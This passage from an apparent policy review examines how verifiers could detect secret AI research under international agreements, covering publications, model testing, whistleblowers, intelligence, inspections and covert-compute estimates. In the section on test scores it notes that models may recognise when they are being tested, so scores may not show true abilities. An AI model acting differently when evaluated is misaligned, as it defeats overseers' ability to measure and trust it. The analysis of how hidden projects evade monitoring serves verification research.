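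A paper is more useful when analysts can compare it with a declaration. In the South Korean case, published information prompted the enquiry about chemical enrichment, and the government then admitted to an experiment that had ended 23 years earlier. This kind of analysis succeeded there, but very late, and only because somebody had published a clue.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have tried to find such clues automatically. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) look for signs in people's papers that their research is heading towards nuclear technology. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues study how influence spreads through networks of papers and authors over time, and warn that the relevant signs may be buried in large volumes of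 text. These methods could help an analyst decide which institute to ask about first, but they cannot find a project whose staff publish nothing about it.

The papers may also be misleading. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for another IAEA symposium, warns that false information, whether accidental or deliberate, could compromise analysis of scientific literature.

### What AI laboratories publish

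Scher expects the IAEA's practice to transfer easily to public AI research. He thinks it would work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for example by publishing forbidden results for ideological reasons or organising events. That description fits some small groups better than a state project. Scher also expects independent researchers to need contributions from many people, and people who build on one another's work usually have to write it down.

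Silence is much weaker evidence in AI than it was in physics, because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret from competitors. Barnett's study of research compute had to leave out OpenAI's and Google's compute for this reason. In 2026 Scher suggested that if the most capable groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which might be several months behind the frontier.

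Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is hiding research, and assumes that any laboratory hiding research would be silent. Silence would raise the verifier's estimate to 92% if only 1% of honest laboratories were silent, but only to 11% if 90% of them were.

A sudden stop in publishing by a laboratory that has often described its methods is stronger evidence of hidden research than continued silence from one that rarely has. DeepSeek, for example, has often published its methods, but it might also stop for commercial reasons or because the Chinese government told it to. It would be even harder to notice a laboratory withholding only the papers from one hidden project. If a laboratory averages ten papers a year and the number varies by chance, it will publish nine or fewer in 46% of years, so a verifier can infer nothing from one missing paper.

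An agreement that banned capability research would make silence even less useful as evidence of secret work. Papers on the banned subjects should stop in every country that complies, so a state that obeyed the ban would look the same from the outside as one that moved the work into a secret laboratory. A new paper on a banned subject would be more suspicious than silence. Scher also considers requiring laboratories to submit papers on controlled research to the verifier before publication, citing US laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and let the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. Such a review would add another innocent reason for papers to disappear.

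If laboratories submitted their unpublished papers to a verifier, it could see work that the public could not. Szilard proposed something similar in 1939, when he suggested that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. With a dated collection of these papers, an AI verifier could check whether a laboratory's later models used methods that the laboratory had never submitted. This would still depend on researchers writing up their work and handing it over. Szilard worried that young physicists without a reputation would lose too much by not publishing, and wanted to compensate them. AI companies already pay their staff well for work that they don't publish.

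### Testing models for unexplained gains

Even if a laboratory publishes nothing, the models it releases contain evidence about its research. Scher suggests that outside experts test them for gains in ability that the declared work does not explain. Under the MIRI draft treaty, which would restrict both compute and research, any gain would suggest that at least one of the restrictions had failed. Scher considers such tests useful when political resistance prevents inspectors from seeing much of the development.

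Where an agreement permits some progress, the verifier first has to predict how much to expect. A common way to do this is to combine compute and better methods into "effective compute", the amount of computing that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods:

Growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in efficiency

Suppose a laboratory declares that it used four times as much compute for its new model as for its last one. If methods became three times as efficient in the meantime, the verifier should expect 12 times as much effective compute. If the verifier estimates from test results that the new model represents 24 times as much, a factor of two is unexplained. The laboratory may have used twice the compute it declared, or a hidden project may have found a method that makes training twice as efficient.

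But the verifier does not know how much efficiency really improved. If anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement is plausible, the calculation looks like this:

| Growth in efficiency | Expected growth in effective compute | Growth with a hidden doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 24-fold |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 400-fold |

Without hidden work, growth could be anywhere from 4-fold to 200-fold. Growth of 24-fold may mean that efficiency tripled and hidden work doubled effective compute, or that efficiency grew sixfold and the laboratory hid nothing. If efficiency tripled, hidden work would have to multiply effective compute by about 17 before total growth exceeded 200-fold.

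A hidden doubling will stand out regardless of the true rate of efficiency growth only if the highest plausible rate is less than twice the lowest. Published estimates of annual growth range far more widely, from 1.5-fold to 60-fold, though some of the spread comes from measuring different things. Lifland's range for text prediction and general knowledge is roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold. That would give an expected growth of 10- to 14-fold, which a hidden doubling would raise to 20- to 28-fold, so the two ranges do not overlap on those tests. But his estimates describe the whole field, and one laboratory can have an unusually good year.

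Under a complete halt, both factors should stay close to one, so even a modest gain would need an explanation. The output test would therefore work best under the strictest agreements.

Looking for unexplained capability gains also has an advantage over all the accounts of resources, because it depends on the success of hidden research rather than the resources used. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for less than half a minute, far too little to show in any record of chip use. If the resulting method made later training twice as efficient, the next model would benefit as much as from doubling a months-long training run. Many single changes bring less than a doubling, so a verifier would often have to notice a smaller effect.

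### From test scores to compute

To turn a test score into an amount of effective compute, a verifier needs earlier models whose compute is known. Their scores show how much ability usually rises with compute, so the verifier can estimate how much compute the new model's score would normally require.

If scores on a test rise by five percentage points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the expected 12-fold growth would add 5.4 points and a 24-fold growth would add 6.9, so the hidden doubling would add 1.5 points. On a test with 500 questions, the score of a model that answers 60% correctly has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. The verifier would need about 11,500 questions to detect a 1.5-point gain to the standard the IAEA once used for plutonium, even if the prediction were otherwise exact.

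The prediction would not be exact. According to Scher, AI researchers still lack a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to a model affect its abilities. The relationship in the example might also change when a laboratory trains a larger model than anyone has tested. Scher adds that current tests are not robust to models that recognise when they are being tested, so a score may not show what a model can do in ordinary use. He therefore treats an unexpected result only as a reason to investigate further.

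### Innocent explanations of a gain

In distillation, a laboratory trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. If another developer made the stronger model, the new one benefits from research and compute that don't appear in the laboratory's own accounts. This may be legal, if the laboratory has permission, or a form of theft. Either way, the test would show a large gain even though the laboratory had done little new research. A verifier would need to examine the training data to find out whether distillation had taken place. Scher mentions software that tries to recognise text written by AI, and proposed methods of proving that a developer trained a model on particular data, but says those methods need more research.

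Better data can produce a real improvement with the same compute, even without another model's answers. A laboratory might remove low-quality pages, buy a collection of expert solutions to mathematics problems, or correct mistakes. Scher notes that an agreement might restrict some of these improvements, but that they are hard to define and detect. He suggests limits on the amount of AI-generated data, on the models that may produce it, or on the subjects it covers. Without such limits, a laboratory whose model improved more than expected could truthfully say that it had cleaned its data.

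A model's score can rise without the model improving if test questions leak into its training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions, but one question in ten appears in the training data with its answer. If the model now gets all of those right, its score rises to 64%. On the test in the example, where tenfold effective compute adds five points, those four points would look like a sixfold increase in effective compute. The laboratory may not know that this happened, because the questions could have been on a web page it collected. Fresh, secret questions would avoid the problem, but the verifier would have to give them to the earlier models too and keep replacing them as laboratories saw them.

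Letting a model draft many answers and pick the best also raises its score, so the verifier should give every model the same computing time per question. Even then, a developer could say it designed the new model to use that time better.

Comparing scores across several tests would help to separate these explanations. Leaked questions should raise the score on one test but not on similar ones, while a more efficient general training method should improve results in many subjects. Better mathematics data would mostly improve mathematics scores. Distillation is harder to recognise, because a good imitation may improve at everything the original model does well.

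### Models that nobody sees

The verifier can't test a model it has never been given. Scher says this method cannot work when development is entirely secret. A state project has no customers and no need to release anything, so it could build a very capable model without publishing any scores for others to question.

A declared laboratory usually wants to sell its models, which gives the verifier a chance to test them. But the laboratory may use a model internally for months before selling it. By the time outsiders find an unexplained gain, the research behind it may be old. Scher suggests that verifiers get access before release. They could also ask for access to internal models, although this would depend on the laboratory disclosing every such model.

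The small group would probably have trouble producing a model strong enough to attract attention. It might discover a better training method but would need far more chips to use it fully. Scher expects groups with small secret clusters to want time on the large monitored ones, where a review of the training code could reveal the unfamiliar method. But a state project with 100,000 chips of its own would not have to submit its code to anyone.

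## Insiders, intelligence services and inspections

Even a secret state project needs people to build it and run it, and any of them could tell a verifier what they know.

### What insiders know

The researchers on a hidden project know the most about it, but other people also have useful information. An electrician may know how much power a supposed warehouse draws, and a purchasing clerk may know where the servers went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three things that insiders could report: forbidden work, a false declaration, and attempts to get around the verifier's other checks.

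An employee may also know something important without realising it. Someone who has spent six months testing a new training method may have no idea that the laboratory told the verifier her team was maintaining a product. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple way for staff to check what their employer has declared:

1. The laboratory puts its declaration, such as its training code and the division of chips among projects, on a personal computer.
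2. The verifier takes only a hash of the files, to check that they match what the laboratory has declared elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen.
4. She tells the verifier in private whether anything is wrong.

They would hold these meetings in a building guarded by the verifier, because an employer or a state might watch people's homes and tamper with their phones. The laboratory would have to send relevant staff there regularly, and everyone would stay equally long so that a long visit would not reveal who had informed. If the laboratory sent impostors, they could report that too. A company with 100,000 employees, such as TSMC, could send only a selection of them.

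No government would send the staff of a secret state project to such a meeting. These staff would have to contact the verifier on their own, perhaps while travelling abroad, and at much greater risk.

Where AI systems do the research, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone at a dishonest laboratory would have to remove that training and could become a whistleblower, but the work might involve only one person.

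### Why people speak or stay silent

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors in the 1990s about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him, and the scandal became public only in 1998. An insider with good evidence may need to take it to someone outside the organisation.

Some people will not look for such a person. They may believe in the project, fear prison or worry about their families. A researcher who suspects that the rival power is cheating may even think it wrong to report his own side.

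A clear order from a leader can encourage insiders to report secret work. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled about 700 pages. Scher cites this order as a model for national leaders, who could declare that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. However, a leader who had approved a secret project could make the same declaration.

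Money is another incentive for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Merrill Lynch, a bank that misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and three whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%.

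A similar scheme could work for a declared laboratory, which has money and a regulator that can fine it. It would be harder to use against a state project, because nobody can collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay, so the parties to an agreement would probably have to set aside the reward money in advance. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian state.

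Rewards and asylum can also attract people with false stories. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government relied partly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted he had made them up.

### Legal protection in late 2026

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. The directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

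Insiders can use an encrypted online tool to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The tool is open to people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

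California's frontier AI law bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The provisions cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher or a data-centre technician may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders find free legal advice, says the SEC's rules may protect some people in the United States.

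All these laws mainly protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law, and no law yet requires a company to declare its capability research. An engineer who revealed secret research might therefore have exposed nothing illegal, and might have broken a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act's exemptions for military systems and for models still in development make protection even less likely. An agreement that created a duty to declare research would need to protect people who report breaches of that duty.

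### The arithmetic of secrecy

The more people know a secret, and the longer they have to keep it, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. If N people know the secret for t years, and each has the same independent chance p of leaking it in a year, then:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, estimated p from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The second was the FBI scandal, which Grimes estimated also stayed secret for six years. The third was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years.

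He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, which gave about 4 leaks per million person-years. For the FBI he counted 500 people, which gave 245 per million, 60 times the PRISM rate.

The table shows the chance of a leak within five years. The last column assumes a 1% chance per person each year, about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate, to show what a very successful reward scheme might achieve.

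| People who know | 4 per million | 245 per million | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 46% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Grimes uses a slightly different formula, but for these cases its results are within five percentage points of those in the table. He concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but his figures support this only if p is near his high estimate. A project that must keep the chance of a leak below 5% for five years could have at most about 2,500 members at his low estimate and 42 at his high one.

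Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the estimates are not reliable at all. Grimes could only use secrets that came out, which probably makes p too high. He also counted everyone in an organisation instead of only the people who knew, which makes p too low. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, the estimate from that case would be 100 times higher. Nobody knows which error is larger.

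The three cases also differ from one another. Hagen points out that the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret from other doctors. The people who exposed the three cases worked in the same institutions and found out about the wrongdoing without having taken part in it. At a declared laboratory, the people most likely to report a hidden project may therefore be colleagues who come across it, and the formula should count them too.

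A leak must also be believed before it leads to detection. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that changed few minds because outsiders could not tell whether they were true. If a verifier believed only one leak in ten, the 17% chance of a leak from a group of 150 over five years would become about a 2% chance of a leak that is believed. Hagen adds that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. If the same 150 people needed secrecy for two years instead of five, the chance of a leak would be 7%, before allowing for disbelief.

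A state project would take many more than 150 people to build, but most of them might think they were working on an ordinary data centre. This method has little chance of detecting the small group unless its members know someone who disapproves.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height.

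Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The convention had no inspectors who could check it.

The scale of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described much more of it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme that year.

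If 30,000 people took part from 1975, when the convention came into force, to 1989, they kept the secret for 420,000 person-years. Grimes's high estimate predicts about 100 leaks in that time, and his low estimate predicts fewer than two. The history fits the low estimate much better. Soviet citizens could rarely travel or speak to foreigners, and many staff probably knew little beyond their own task.

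The case is a serious warning about the state project. Biopreparat's laboratories were large enough for satellites to photograph, but they looked like pharmaceutical plants. A secret AI data centre could similarly pass for a commercial one. The evidence about Biopreparat came from a senior person who happened to get out.

### Natanz and the work of intelligence services

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a plant for enriching uranium. Iran began feeding uranium into centrifuges there that June, about ten months after the announcement. But Iran later admitted that its centrifuge programme had begun in 1985, 17 years before the announcement.

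It is uncertain who discovered Iran's sites. In his study of nuclear verification, Baker is persuaded by the argument that US intelligence had told the IAEA about them before the exiles spoke. He counts four states in which the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, the fourth, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four, although nearly all of these cases involved states that had not brought the Additional Protocol into force.

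Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit informants and take better satellite pictures than an international agency can, and they don't need the other state's permission. US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, barred each side from interfering with the other's remote monitoring. Baker and colleagues think other countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong interest in catching the other.

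But these services can be slow or miss things. In a 1983 report quoted by Baker, the IAEA considered it "probable" that they would detect any significant nuclear facility a state had failed to report. Iraq's programme proved this wrong eight years later. When Russia developed a missile banned by a treaty with the United States, the US government took about five years to accuse it openly. By Baker's account, this was still early enough to matter, because Russia needed another two years to finish testing. By contrast, a state AI project could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

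An intelligence service may also know something it cannot prove in public without exposing an informant. The accused state can then call the report disinformation. Inspectors are useful here because they can follow up a tip and produce their own evidence.

### Why Scher puts these sources first

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and sorts them by target and priority. For secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first, then intelligence on known high-risk targets, then the search for unknown ones. He gives three main reasons. These methods already exist, whereas many technical ones still need years of development. A whistleblower scheme is also cheap and hard to misuse for repression. Finally, secret AI research offers little else to look for, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and the research may need few chips.

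He calls the ranking informal, and it rests more on judgement than measurement. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the same sources. They say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

A ban might make loyal accomplices harder to find. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if states made it a crime. If a secret project wanted 150 researchers and only one in ten of those it approached agreed to join, it would have to approach 1,500 people, and the 1,350 who refused would know that someone had tried to recruit them. To exploit this, Scher proposes sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters or as buyers of computing time. Refusals would be less of a risk for a state that could order its scientists to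 take part.

### Interviews

Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody intends to report one. If ten people have to tell the same false story about how they spent the year, an interviewer may find that their accounts differ. Inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews partly to reach staff whose employers stop them from contacting a verifier.

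Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a list both sides had agreed in advance, to protect trade secrets. Knowing the questions also makes it easier to rehearse the answers. The method should therefore work best for large projects, where more people have to remember the same story.

Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose ten of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers work on a hidden project, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag eight of the ten and 99 of the others, so only about 7% of the people flagged would be working on the project. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on better lie detectors because governments could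 abuse them.

### Auditors who stay

An auditor who works at a laboratory every day can notice things a visitor would miss, such as a team that never presents its results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for organisations with the skills to do forbidden research.

The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect because a plant does much the same thing every day, whereas a frontier laboratory is always trying something new. An auditor at a laboratory would need to understand the research well enough to recognise an unfamiliar method. Few people can do that, and many of them have worked for the laboratory or one of its competitors.

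In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The pledges are voluntary, unlike inspections at nuclear plants. An evaluator who only tests a finished model for dangerous abilities learns little about the experiments behind it. To look for hidden research, an evaluator would also need the list of running jobs, the right to question staff, and permission to report findings outside the company.

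Scher considers a lighter option, in which laboratories keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs and hand over a selection on request. Companies would accept this more readily, but he expects it to produce weaker evidence. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. US law already requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Each employee who signs would have a reason to ask questions, though the signatures would not stop a determined violator.

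### Challenge inspections

When a tip points to an undeclared site, inspectors have to visit it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. A council of member states can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, inspections cannot begin until its council agrees by consensus. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

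No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A likely reason is that an accuser who turned out to be wrong would look foolish, might reveal an informant, and could expect a demand for an inspection in return. The IAEA can carry out similar "special inspections" under its ordinary agreements but rarely does. Baker reports that it did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a reactor.

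Asking questions has sometimes been more productive. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, the government said it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran told the agency that nothing had happened at one site during a certain period, but satellite images showed activity there. A false answer gives the verifier a specific claim to check, and a refusal to answer is a reason for suspicion.

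Fast access would matter more for AI inspections than for chemical weapons inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Chemicals can leave traces in soil and on equipment long after that. A large data centre would also still be there, and its existence would prove a violation if the state had never declared it. But to find out what the chips had been computing, inspectors would depend on files that somebody could have deleted before they got into the site.

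## How likely detection is when the evidence is combined

A verifier would often have several weak signs of hidden research at once, but rarely proof. These signs might include a gap in a country's chip count, a warehouse that draws more electricity than a warehouse should need, and a group of engineers who have disappeared from public view. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how strongly these signs together indicate hidden research.

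### How weak signals add up

The verifier starts with its prior odds, an estimate made before any of the signals appeared. A 5% chance of a hidden project is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if there is a hidden project ÷ chance of the signal if there is none

If the signals are independent, the verifier can multiply their ratios:

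New odds = prior odds × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2 × ratio of signal 3

Suppose the chip gap has a likelihood ratio of 4, the electricity reading 3 and the missing engineers 2. The chip gap alone would raise the verifier's estimate from 5% to about 17%. All three together would multiply the odds by 24, from 1:19 to 24:19, which is a probability of about 56%.

But suppose analysts had inferred the chip gap partly from the same electricity reading. If the reading adds no new information, its ratio of 3 is left out of the calculation. The odds are then 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

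Even a real hidden project would seldom produce all three signals. Suppose the chip gap appears in 40% of cases with a hidden project and 10% of cases without one, the electricity signal in 30% and 10%, and the engineer signal in 40% and 20%. The ratios are still 4, 3 and 2, but all three signals would appear together in only about 5% of cases with a hidden project. A verifier who reacted to any one signal would notice 75% of hidden projects but would also suspect 35% of states without one, and with a 5% prior, only one alarm in ten would be correct. If no signal appeared, the estimated probability of a hidden project would fall only from 5% to 2%.

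### Signals with a common cause

Evidence from chips, electricity and staff is likely to be correlated because a data centre needs all three. If a government has a classified data centre for intelligence analysis, its chips may be missing from the count, its power use may be unexplained and its engineers may not publish. A verifier who multiplied the three likelihood ratios would be treating one data centre as three independent pieces of evidence for undisclosed AI research.

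Concealment can also affect several signals together. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Suppose instead that the state has an even chance of hiding the site well, and that each method has a 10% chance of finding a well-hidden site and a 90% chance of finding a poorly hidden one. Each method still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 64%.

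A government is well placed to cause this kind of failure because customs records, electricity bills and employment files all pass through institutions it controls. Evidence from outside its reach is therefore more useful than another domestic record. Iraq could not change its foreign suppliers' invoices, for example, and no state can edit another state's satellite images. A declared laboratory has less control, since it may write its own timesheets and job descriptions, but its electricity bills usually come from a separate company.

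### Detection in time

Detection has to leave other states enough time to ask questions, send inspectors, agree on what they found and act before the project succeeds. The requirement is:

Time to detect + time to respond < time the project needs

Suppose a response takes a year and the verifier has the same chance of finding the project in each year. The chance of finding it early enough is then:

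| Time the project needs | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year | 40% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 years | 34% | 59% | 87% |
| 10 years | 61% | 87% | 99% |

Slowing the project can help as much as improving the search. If the chance of detection is 20% each year, a project that needs ten years instead of two is about 2.5 times as likely to be found before it finishes (89% instead of 36%).

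The nuclear record suggests that a one-year response is optimistic. South Korea took more than six years to explain its plutonium particles. The verifier has extra time if a state must build a new site, because construction can be visible long before any chips run, but not if the state hid existing chips before the agreement began.

The verifier also has to guess how far a hidden project has got. MIRI has discussed a closely supervised "shadow" project, in which international authorities would see what they could achieve with the number of chips they think an evader has. MIRI has mixed feelings about it, since the authorities would be doing the research that the agreement is meant to stop.

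### Plan A's estimates

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate both the size and the speed of a secret project. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026 as a scenario that recommends a course of action. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that each side can audit.

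Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects the two countries to trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and chip makers have customer records.

A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI compute China could divert if it started a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's list of further research, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Commenters disagree about whether the 1.5 million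 figure already accounts for the chance of detection.

Either share would be small by recent standards. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's stock then, 13 times the share in the scenario's branch. The comparison is a little unfair to the plan, because those smugglers faced weakly enforced export controls rather than a joint search by both governments. Still, it suggests that keeping the share to 0.25% would take much better enforcement.

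The plan relies on such a project being slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, would be six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has. If the same relationship holds across that 200-fold gap, the project would be about 60 times slower than all the world's AI research combined, with a range of roughly 18 to 120.

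Astral Codex Ten estimates that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" and gives this as one reason the agreement should achieve its aims within that period. But the time needed depends heavily on the number of chips. By the same rule, a project that needs ten years with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over four with 1.5 million, and about 35 with the state project's 100,000. So the difference between the branch's figure and the supplement's median could determine whether a slow verifier would detect the project in time.

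The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It wants to speed up work on lie detectors and on AI systems that could audit a site without revealing its secrets. Reliable versions of either would make detection much easier, but today's lie detectors are far too weak.

Several critics think the plan underestimates the danger. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that researchers who can publish freely may find an algorithm so efficient that limits on large clusters no longer matter. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for pretraining. A third notes that the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress. The plan also lets lawful research advance mainly by adding chips. A commenter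 on the further-research list explains that this is because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects.

Keeping ideas secret would not fully solve this. The first reader suggests having American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories and keep advanced methods from everyone else. Another participant in the discussion objects that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and either could use it in secret.

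Other critics think the plan puts too much emphasis on secret projects. One estimates a more than 70% chance that espionage would discover a covert project if the great powers had taken the danger seriously enough to dismantle the supply of chips. He also believes most chips break after about five years. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace most of its hardware, and each replacement would be another chance to catch it.

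### How the three evaders compare

The ratings below are rough judgements of how likely each kind of evidence is to reveal each evader. They assume an agreement that includes chip registers, monitoring at declared sites and a right to inspect.

| Evidence | State project | Declared laboratory | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Moderate: an accurate national balance could show 100,000 missing chips | None: every chip is in its place | None: a few chips are lost in any error |
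| Power, heat and buildings | Moderate: one large site is conspicuous, many small ones are not | Weak: the site is known and already busy | None: the site looks like an ordinary office |
| Purchases and payments | Moderate: orders are huge, but a state can keep domestic ones secret | Weak: permitted work needs the same equipment | Weak: a single server is a normal purchase |
| Records of chip use | None: nobody monitors an undeclared site | Moderate: sampling finds large false jobs but can miss small or mislabelled experiments | None: its own chips are not monitored |
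| Researchers' careers | Weak: young or locally trained staff may be on no list | Weak: staff keep the same job and salary | Weak: members need not be known experts |
| Publications | Weak: silence has many innocent causes | Weak: laboratories already keep secrets | Weak: useful only if members publish or boast |
| Tests of models | None: it need not release a model | Moderate: it wants to sell its models | Weak: it can rarely build a strong one |
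| Insiders | Moderate: many people are involved, but they take great risks by talking | Moderate: colleagues may notice, and some have legal protection | Weak: few people know, and they are probably loyal |
| Intelligence services | Moderate: they gave the main leads in most known nuclear cases | Moderate: they can target a known company, but its permitted work looks similar | Weak: they do not know whom to watch |
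| Inspections and interviews | Strong once there is an address, otherwise none | Moderate: auditors can compare staff accounts with the code | Weak: there is no reason to visit |

The state project and the declared laboratory each have several moderate entries, so combined evidence could plausibly expose either one. Exposing the state project depends almost entirely on finding an address to inspect, because an inspection can turn suspicion into proof.

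The small group is much harder to find, partly because the prior odds for any one office are low. The verifier can put a state on a short list of suspects, but would have to pick the group's office out of perhaps a million. If the same three signals, with a combined ratio of 24, pointed to one office, the odds that it was the group's would still be only about 1 in 42,000. The main protection against this group is that its research is slow.

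### Political will or physical limits

MIRI's researchers think a strong agreement could deal with secret projects. Replying to the objection that states would cheat, they say the main obstacle to verification is a lack of political will more than physical impossibility, at least for now. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. He expects this to be too few to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict.

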